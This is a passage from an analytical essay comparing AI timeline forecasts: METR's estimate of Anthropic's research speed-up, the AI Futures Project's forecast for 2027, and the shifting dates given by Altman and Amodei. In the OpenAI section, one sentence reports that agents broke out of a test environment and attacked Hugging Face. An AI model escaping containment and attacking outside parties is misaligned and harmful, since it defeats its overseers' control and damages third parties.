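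Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speedup. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

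### Why a doubling surprised the forecasters

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone adds 0.72, which gives a similar factor of 1.72.

Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. The speedup figure was also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after a year in which progress had lagged behind it.

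A 1.7-fold gain in overall progress is much larger than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why, taking a doubling of progress as the example. By then she worked at METR, but she had no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

- **Algorithms.** Progress comes from more computation and from better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. They would have to improve three times as fast if the two had contributed equally before. Cotra used a range of two to three.
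- **Labour.** Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold.
- **Harder problems.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 was tenfold.

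She called the result very uncertain. But Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, and in August Kokotajlo had put the uplift for coding at only 2.

The surprise depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's progress had sped up only 1.3-fold, the low figure that METR would not have found surprising, the same calculation would put AI's effect at 1.24. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that year. An effect of 1.24 falls within that range, so it would have given forecasters little reason to change their dates.

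### From the speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
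| Extend the growing effect of each index point on AI's help with research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, in which better software alone sustains an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Automation then sped up progress further, an effect the simpler methods mostly leave out. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because many of the fastest simulations had climbed more steeply to 1.7.

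Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from new data, but here it kept only simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If METR's estimate is too high, the filter kept the wrong simulations and the forecast is too early. The straight-line method is more robust, since it assumes no further acceleration and still gives a date in 2027. But it assumes that research taste keeps pace with scores on well-specified tasks, and that assumption has the least direct evidence of any part of the forecast. The group had seen preliminary results in August from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but those tasks also had checkable answers.

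Most of the six methods depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or reports from Anthropic's employees, so they don't independently confirm one another. The method that relies most directly on the employees' reports gives the latest date. The authors thought that its assumption of steady exponential growth might be too cautious, but that the employees might be too optimistic.

All the authors nevertheless concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they urged companies to pause or slow development because they did not expect anyone to align such a system in time.

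They published quickly and said the modelling could contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Their attempt to explain why the August model had been so wrong was "highly preliminary". Until they know the reason, it is hard to say how far to trust the same model's new dates.

### Objections to the November forecast

People disagree about whether Anthropic's scores show a faster trend or a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's graph in several ways and suspected that METR's trend lines made the acceleration look clearer than it was in the data. A large jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. The difference matters because a jump from one unusually large model might not happen again, whereas a faster trend would add to progress every month.

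Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone could support the idea of a single jump, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule it out. dprkay accepts that METR's data exclude a jump with no acceleration afterwards. They still disagree about the size of the acceleration, and 1.63 is within METR's confidence interval.

Bottlenecks could also limit acceleration. In July, METR (2026) listed possible shortages of data, of computation for training or running models, and of capacity for experiments. It did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The November study likewise found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding.

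Mowshowitz mainly complained that so many forecasters had been surprised. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier, and people at the labs had been warning for some time that progress was accelerating. He changed his own views only slightly and thought that anyone who changed theirs a lot had been wrong before. This is a fair criticism of the August forecasts, which used employees' reports but discounted them heavily. It doesn't show that the November forecasts are right, because people at the labs could be right about the acceleration but wrong about how long it will last.

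Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. It found that these skills were also improving rapidly but were becoming harder to measure. On 5 December, METR still featured the Anthropic study prominently on its front page, and the November forecasts were still the AI Futures Project's latest.

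## Sam Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given dates in essays, interviews and company announcements, and the milestone usually changes from one statement to the next. He has not published a forecasting model or a set of odds like those that Kokotajlo and Lifland revise every few months.

| Stated | Milestone | Implied date | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | AI that does almost everything, including scientific discovery | After 2031 | "Will" |
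| May 2023 | AI that exceeds experts in most domains and does as much work as a giant corporation | By May 2033 | "Conceivable" |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | March 2030 to June 2038 | "Possible" |
| January 2025 | AGI | By 20 January 2029 | "Probably" |
| September 2025 | Models that do things people can't | By 2030 | "Very surprised" if not |
| October 2025 | AI research intern | September 2026 | Company goal |
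| October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal |
| August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | Expects it |

Only Altman's January 2025 and August 2026 statements are about AGI. In the first he put its arrival before 2029, and in the second he put it around 2026, which is about two years earlier but consistent with the first. He may have come to expect AGI sooner, or he may have expected it around 2026 all along.

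### The forecasts of 2021 to 2024

In January 2025 Altman admitted that when OpenAI began, he had picked a "totally random" year for the company to build AGI, NDTV reports. He chose 2025, a decade after OpenAI's founding.

Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) predicts three stages of AI progress but gives no date for AGI. Within five years, programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten, they would work on assembly lines and perhaps become companions. In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries. Clark (2023), in *Moore's law for Everything*, quotes another line in which Altman predicts that smart machines will speed up this progress by helping to build smarter ones.

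Altman was right about the first stage but predicted discovery too late, placing it after factory work. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the end of November 2026. That was more than four years before the third stage was due to begin.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Altman and his fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international agency to inspect the most powerful AI projects. They thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They could have written this even if they gave it only a 5% chance, because a small chance was enough to argue that governments should prepare.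 The sentence therefore doesn't show when they thought such AI would probably arrive.

In early 2024 Altman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expected "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade and possibly somewhat sooner. His only description of them was that people would find them remarkable, and many people already thought that of GPT-4.

Altman (2024) gave his best-known date on 23 September 2024 in *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, a less exact estimate than the phrase suggests.

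| "A few thousand" taken as | Years | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 days | 5.5 | March 2030 |
| 3,000 days | 8.2 | December 2032 |
| 5,000 days | 13.7 | June 2038 |

Altman's range for the arrival of superintelligence is more than eight years wide, and he called arrival within it only possible. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) presented the forecast as a sign that AI could surpass people sooner than many expect. That is true of the early end of the range, but the late end is five years after the ten-year mark in the 2023 proposal, so it is hard to tell whether Altman's view had changed.

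### Whether Altman predicted AGI for 2025

Some people believe that Altman predicted AGI for 2025, based on his interview with Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Recall's *How To Build The Future* (2024) dates the interview to 8 November. Asked what he was excited about for 2025, Altman first answered "AGI", according to the exchange quoted in the newsletter Don't Fear AI. By the end of the month, Robb (2024) had reported in *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us* that Altman believed AI would at least match human intelligence within a year.

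This was probably not a forecast. Altman could have been excited about working towards AGI in 2025 without expecting to finish it that year, and he gave neither a definition nor odds. Two months later, in January, he made the much more modest claim that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. When hints from OpenAI employees set off rumours that the company already had AGI, he told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025).

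### January to September 2025

Altman gave his clearest AGI forecast in an interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January 2025. According to NDTV, he said, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term." Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. "Probably" means more than an even chance, so Altman's median date for AGI was no later than that.

In the same interview he undermined the forecast by calling AGI "a very sloppy term". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes his explanation that OpenAI ranks AI systems on five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation, and that at every level some people would call a system AGI. If so, his forecast could come true at almost any level. He hoped the levels would replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI.

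That week Altman also published *Reflections*, an essay about OpenAI's history, in which he wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. OpenAI's traditional definition, from its charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". His claim is about method and doesn't give a date for AGI. Another post soon afterwards described AGI as "coming into view", which also gives no date. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI is progressing faster than Moore’s law* quoted that phrase in its headline.

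By the summer Altman had moved on to the "singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. On 10 June, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. He thought superintelligence was close but gave no year for it or for AGI. He also made two smaller forecasts: systems that produce novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, which has come true, and robots that do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. In 2021 he had expected the robots to come first.

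Six days later, at a Y Combinator event, he spoke of "unimaginable super intelligence" in 10 or 20 years, unless something went hugely wrong. That would be 2035 to 2045, which seems late for something he had just called close. But in The Singju Post's transcript, the remark runs together with a memory of OpenAI's early days, so he may not have meant it as a current forecast. "Unimaginable" also suggests a system well beyond the first superintelligence.

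In September Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no extraordinarily capable models that could do things people cannot. Fortune (2025) called this perhaps his boldest prediction yet about AI surpassing human intelligence. He was more confident than he had been on the Lex Fridman podcast. But the milestone is easy to meet, because a system could do one thing that no person can and still be far from AGI.

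### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for access to its technology, and that access was to end when OpenAI reached AGI. Their contract therefore also needed a definition of AGI, and the two companies had agreed on AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*.

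Under the clause, OpenAI would gain from reaching AGI early, because it could then keep its best technology to itself, while Microsoft would gain from a late date. A profit figure is harder to argue about than the charter's definition, so it protected Microsoft from a premature announcement. But profit is a poor measure of ability, because a system could outperform people at most work and earn little if competitors sold something similar at a low price, and a much weaker system could reach $100 billion if enough people paid for it.

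The companies changed these terms on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

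An AGI declaration still affected money and research secrets, but it could no longer end Microsoft's access to the models, and OpenAI could not trigger it alone. The new terms may have made it easier for OpenAI's leaders to use the term "AGI" loosely in 2026, since their personal opinions had no effect on the contract.

### From forecasts to goals

On the same day in October, Altman said in a livestream that OpenAI was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the assistant would use large amounts of computation to speed up researchers' work significantly. He said the automated researcher, due in March 2028, would complete large research projects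 independently.

Unlike Altman's AGI forecasts, these goals are plans that OpenAI can pursue by moving staff and chips. They also avoid the argument over what counts as AGI by naming a job that AI should do. This follows from Altman's complaint in January that the term was too vague to track progress. OpenAI gave no probability for either goal, and Altman wrote at the time that the company might totally fail to build the researcher.

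Pachocki made one forecast at the event, that superintelligence was possibly less than a decade away, which would be before late 2035. He meant systems smarter than people in many key areas, which is a lower bar than being much better than the best humans at virtually everything.

### What OpenAI reported in September 2026

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal on time, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also restates the March 2028 goal for an automated researcher and reports "strong progress" towards it.

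Much of the published evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI agents:

- In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours in total. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.
- The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.
- Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power.

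The first figure measures how long OpenAI's agents worked, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless describes it as more than three days of research output for every human day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly describes it as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, which is different from the number of researchers they could replace.

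The evidence on whether agents succeed is more relevant but more limited. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The text gives no such figure for tasks of several days, which the definition of an intern includes. Agents did almost no high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

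Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The definition matters most. In October 2025 Pachocki had described the intern as something that would significantly speed up research, but eleven months later OpenAI defined it by the tasks it could do. On the speed-up, OpenAI wrote only that its figures fit a broad internal impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research. It did not estimate how much faster its models were improving, which METR later measured at Anthropic. The claim to have built the intern is plausible under OpenAI's definition, but an outsider could not have shown that the company had missed its goal.

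The next goal, an automated researcher, is much harder. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI intends it to work under human supervision, so it might not meet the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers.

Safety concerns could also delay OpenAI's March 2028 goal. In July the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. If they do, OpenAI could choose to slow down and miss its goal.

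### How Altman's use of "AGI" changed

In the Y Combinator interview, Altman recalled that OpenAI had said from the start that it was pursuing AGI, when people in the field thought this was impossibly crazy (Ochtarcus, *How To Build The Future*). By January 2025 he thought the term AGI was sloppy. In another interview he called AGI a fuzzy concept for which he had several definitions, and was more interested in AI's new ability to help make discoveries (Windows Central, *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI*).

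In the summer of 2026, people at OpenAI began to suggest that AGI had arrived or was about to. On 27 July, days after the Hugging Face attack became public, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported a claim that went further than AGI. A week later, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, appeared on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to the firm's summary of the episode, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he believes that society may already have entered an "AGI-era" without fully recognising it, because people quietly got used to abilities that were unimaginable a few years earlier. He also expects the biggest changes to come gradually.

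Achiam explains why nobody might notice AGI's arrival, but this doesn't show that AGI has already arrived, since people also get used to technology that falls well short of it. It is also easier to enter an "AGI era" than to build AGI, because there is no test for whether such an era has begun.

Altman himself was more cautious about AGI that month. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reports that he told TIME he expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI. He thought its next model, Astra, would be the first to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called very AGI-like. On 2 September he told Axios (2026) that much more capable models were coming soon and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody".

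OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. Brockman, now the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He thought the milestone "might be about this model" but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. His statement was not a formal declaration of AGI, which would have gone to a panel under the 2025 contract.

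These statements are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own schedule. If AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work and arrives by the end of 2026, it comes at least 14 months before OpenAI's March 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher. The AI Futures Project instead expects AI to take over AI research first and match top experts at everything else later. OpenAI's order could still be right if AI research is unusually hard to automate, or if the company expects to beat its March 2028 goal. More likely, its leaders now use "AGI" to mean something less than full automation of their own jobs.

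By the end of November, Altman and Brockman had argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added on X that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. The two gave no date for superintelligence, but they treated it as close enough to need rules.

In his most recent statement, on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. In July he had said it had already arrived, and a year before that he had placed humanity past the event horizon, so he does not use "singularity" to mean a fixed milestone. On the podcast, he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, would go well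 for people, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. In January 2025 he had thought AGI would probably arrive by the start of 2029, but he now said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029 because people have little intuition for what models much smarter than themselves could do.

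## Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used the same milestone, "powerful AI", since October 2024, which makes his dates easier to compare than Altman's. He and his company have repeatedly named 2026 and 2027, sometimes as possible dates and sometimes as expected ones.

| Stated | Arrival date | Years remaining | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | August 2025 to August 2026 | 2–3 | "Could" |
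| October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | More than 1 | "Could come as early as" |
| Late 2024 and January 2025 | 2026 to 2027 | 1–3 | Reported second-hand |
| February 2025 | 2026 or 2027, and no later than 2030 | 1–3 | "Possibly", then "almost certainly" |
| March 2025, submission | Late 2026 or 2027 | 1.5–3 | "Could emerge as soon as" |
| March 2025, submission | By 20 January 2029 | Under 4 | "Will" |
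| March 2025, web post | Late 2026 or early 2027 | 1.5–2 | "We expect" |
| January 2026 | January 2027 to January 2028 | 1–2 | "Could be as little as" |
| February 2026 | February 2027 to February 2029 | 1–3 | "50/50" hunch |
| June 2026 | June 2027 to June 2028 | 1–2 | "Likely", if scaling continues |
| By August 2026 | The next few years | – | "We expect" |

The first row is for an easier milestone. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (August 2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when AI would be roughly human-level. Amodei answered that an AI that seems like a generally well-educated person after an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years". He added that it might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy.

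### How the wording changed

In October 2024 Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. Lockwood's personal website lists two further statements from the next few months that gave 2026 to 2027. Amodei added an outer limit of 2030 in a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit.

Anthropic's official forecast dates from March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on AI policy. In its submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also wrote, without qualification, that such AI would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. But in a web post about the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's essay, which gives only an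 earliest date. The company's best-known forecast is therefore stronger than what its chief executive had written.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly reported the hedged range in Amodei's January 2026 essay as a "strong belief" that powerful AI would arrive within a year or two.

Amodei first put odds on an early date in February 2026, when Patel interviewed him again for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that powerful AI would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. That puts his median between February 2028 and February 2029, the only date in the table that can serve as a median. Later in the interview he said he had predicted powerful AI for "2026, maybe 2027" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but this too is a stronger prediction than the one he wrote. He said he still had that hunch, but wouldn't be surprised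 to be off by a year or two.

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer". By August, Anthropic's website said more vaguely that the company expected powerful AI "in the next few years".

### Why he expects it soon

Amodei told Patel that he had held the same basic view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued there that clever methods matter much less than a few inputs, chiefly computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and a goal that a model can keep getting better at. He thinks models have since progressed from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student and then to the beginnings of professional work, within a year or two of when he expected. This comparison is similar to Aschenbrenner's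 school comparison and has the same weakness.

He has also become more confident. In 2019 he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that scaling would lead to powerful AI. By February 2026 he gave a 90% chance of it arriving within ten years. He put about half of the remaining 10% on disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. The other half covered the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks that are hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a basic scientific discovery. Half an hour later he gave 95% or 99% for the same ten years.

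Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it expected a "country of geniuses" so soon. Amodei replied that a company has to order data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually, a rate that would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If the company bought computing power on that scale and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He also thought large revenues might lag powerful AI by a year or two, or conceivably five.

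This is a reasonable answer, because ordering too much could destroy the company, while ordering too little would only reduce its sales. But it means Anthropic's budget is poor evidence of when its leaders expect powerful AI.

### What powerful AI requires

Amodei's definition has six items, which he repeated almost unchanged in January 2026. The evidence in the table comes from several systems, but a single system would have to meet the whole definition.

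| Requirement | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so that it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch | Strong in mathematics, where AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis by the end of November 2026, as Landymore reported. Much weaker on novels. |
| Uses a computer in every way a remote worker can, more skilfully than the best humans | Partial. Amodei recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rising from about 15% in late 2024 to 65–70% in early 2026. |
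| Carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own | Partial. OpenAI reported agents that complete some tasks of a few days, but people direct them and often step in. |
| Needs no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Hard to score, since the definition sets no level of skill. |
| Can run as millions of copies, each at about 10–100 times human speed | Hard for outsiders to check, since it depends on the size of the model and the developer's supply of chips. |
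| Copies can work separately or together | Hard to score. OpenAI's figures for how long its agents work don't measure teamwork. |

The theorem example is the only part that AI has clearly met. It falls under the first item, which covers most fields, so meeting it isn't enough to meet even that item.

Anthropic's March 2025 submission gives a definition that is easier to meet than the one in Amodei's essay. It requires AI to match Nobel Prize winners, not necessarily beat them, and leaves out the millions of copies and their speed. The website wording from 2026 is easier still, with "many fields" in place of "most". A system could therefore meet the official forecast without meeting the essay's definition.

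In February 2026 Amodei offered Patel a less formal test, saying that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses in a datacenter existed. He said it clearly did not exist yet.

### Redwood Research's case against early 2027

In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned the official forecast into something people could check. Redwood, an AI-safety research organisation, argued that powerful AI as Amodei describes it should be able to do three things:

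- Carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- Do virtually all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory, in most fields.
- Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter of that work in the United States at once.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. The first is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies.

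Anthropic never attached a probability to its forecast. Redwood took "we expect" to mean more than 50% and "could" to mean perhaps 25%, and settled on about 50% as Anthropic's implied probability. The author put the probability at 6%. A forecaster who gives 50% will often be wrong, so one miss would not discredit Anthropic, but the author thought the company should admit it and change its views.

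Anthropic also hadn't said what progress it expected before powerful AI arrived, so Redwood worked backwards from an arrival date of March 2027. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI of about that ability appears in September 2027. Real progress in October 2025 was roughly four months behind the scenario, so Redwood compressed the scenario's remaining 27 months into 17, about 60% of their original length.

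| Month | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | – |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | – |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | – |

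The author expected progress to be three to four times slower, so December 2026 would look like March 2026 in the table. The main reason was METR's time-horizon trend, which pointed to a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. Redwood halved such figures because work inside AI companies is messier, which gives eight hours, or one working day.

Redwood also considered how AI might beat the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but Redwood thought that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall progress by only about 70%, because research also depends on experiments and ideas. An unexpected breakthrough could help, but breakthroughs large enough to change the trend seemed to come about once a decade. Time horizons could also start growing much faster, but they would have to do so within the next two doublings.

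The author found a simpler argument most persuasive. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software engineering on its own, and now it was fairly good at it, so another 18 months might be enough to automate it fully. However, the last few skills may be the hardest to automate, and matching a decent engineer is easier than matching the best ones. The author also thought powerful AI might come one to four years after AI had automated engineering.

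### How that case looks after 2026

Progress in 2026 was much faster than Redwood expected on the measure it cared about most. In February, Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 15–20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. By November, the AI Futures Project had concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by about 70%. By Redwood's conversion, that corresponds to engineers working ten times as fast, which is beyond the September row of the table. Redwood had expected engineers to work only about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year.

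The evidence for the rest of the schedule is weaker. On that schedule, AI should be able to do virtually all research engineering by December, but OpenAI's September report showed that its agents still often needed human help on tasks of less than a day. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and the low end of its range would put 2026 much closer to what Redwood expected.

Redwood had said in advance that if June 2026 matched the fast progress in the table, it would raise its chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to only about 15%. That caution still seems justified, because most of the AI Futures Project's methods put a Superhuman AI Researcher between July and December 2027, and Redwood considers powerful AI a harder milestone. Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 will therefore probably turn out wrong. But Redwood's view that it would be *clearly* wrong by the middle of that year is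 much less secure than it was. AI might by then be doing nearly all AI research, in which case people would still be arguing about whether the forecast had come true.

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or between June and September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant. He added that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of the code.

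In late 2025 Redwood judged that the 90% forecast had not come true, though it called the situation complicated. AI had probably written more than half of the code Anthropic's engineers added to the company's software, and a larger share of single-use scripts. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI.

In February, Amodei told Patel that what he had forecast had "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He remembered making the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven. His dating would put the deadline as late as December 2025, which would fit the January report much better than the actual deadline in September. Even in June 2026, he claimed only that AI wrote "most of the code" at major AI companies.

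The forecast was therefore wrong for the software industry as a whole, though probably right for Anthropic a few months late. The "at some places" qualification came only afterwards, and without it the forecast reads as a claim about code in general. The twelve-month part is hard to judge because Amodei said only that it "may" happen, although by February some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves.

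Amodei and his critics agree that the share of code written by AI is a weak measure. He listed much harder steps: AI writing all the code, AI doing all of today's engineering tasks from start to finish, and a 90% fall in demand for engineers. He said people had wrongly taken him to mean the last of these. Redwood noted that Anthropic's staff reported being only 20–40% faster in autumn 2025, even though AI wrote much of their code. Engineers who no longer type the code still have to decide what to build and check whether it works.

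### Whether "two to three years" kept moving

Some critics say Amodei always predicts that powerful AI is two or three years away. His 2023 forecast only weakly supports this charge, because it was about how well AI could converse. When Patel spoke to Amodei again in February 2026, he said the forecast had been right. Patel was still unsatisfied, because he had expected a system that could converse so well to automate much of white-collar work. Amodei had warned him in 2023 that it might not.

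Other remarks from the 2023 interview with Patel support the charge better. Amodei suspected that AI would pass all the major thresholds "within a few years", including taking over research from humans and matching the economic output of an average person. Three years later it had not clearly done either, although "a few years" can mean more than three. He had also just told the US Senate that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years, and said the odds could be 50–50. In June 2026, near the end of that period, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks that were already clear.

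In March 2025, Anthropic's submission put the arrival of powerful AI between late 2026 and the end of 2027. By June 2026, Amodei's range was June 2027 to June 2028. Both ends had moved about six to eight months later over 15 months, so the expected wait had shortened by only about half the time that had passed. Between January and June 2026, his estimate of the wait stayed at one to two years.

The charge is therefore partly right, but the slippage is modest, and loose phrases such as "a year or two" could account for some of it. Amodei also became more confident as the dates moved, from "could" in January to "likely" in June. His February forecast can't fail outright for some time, since even the first half of its range runs until February 2028.

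### Slowing down in autumn 2026

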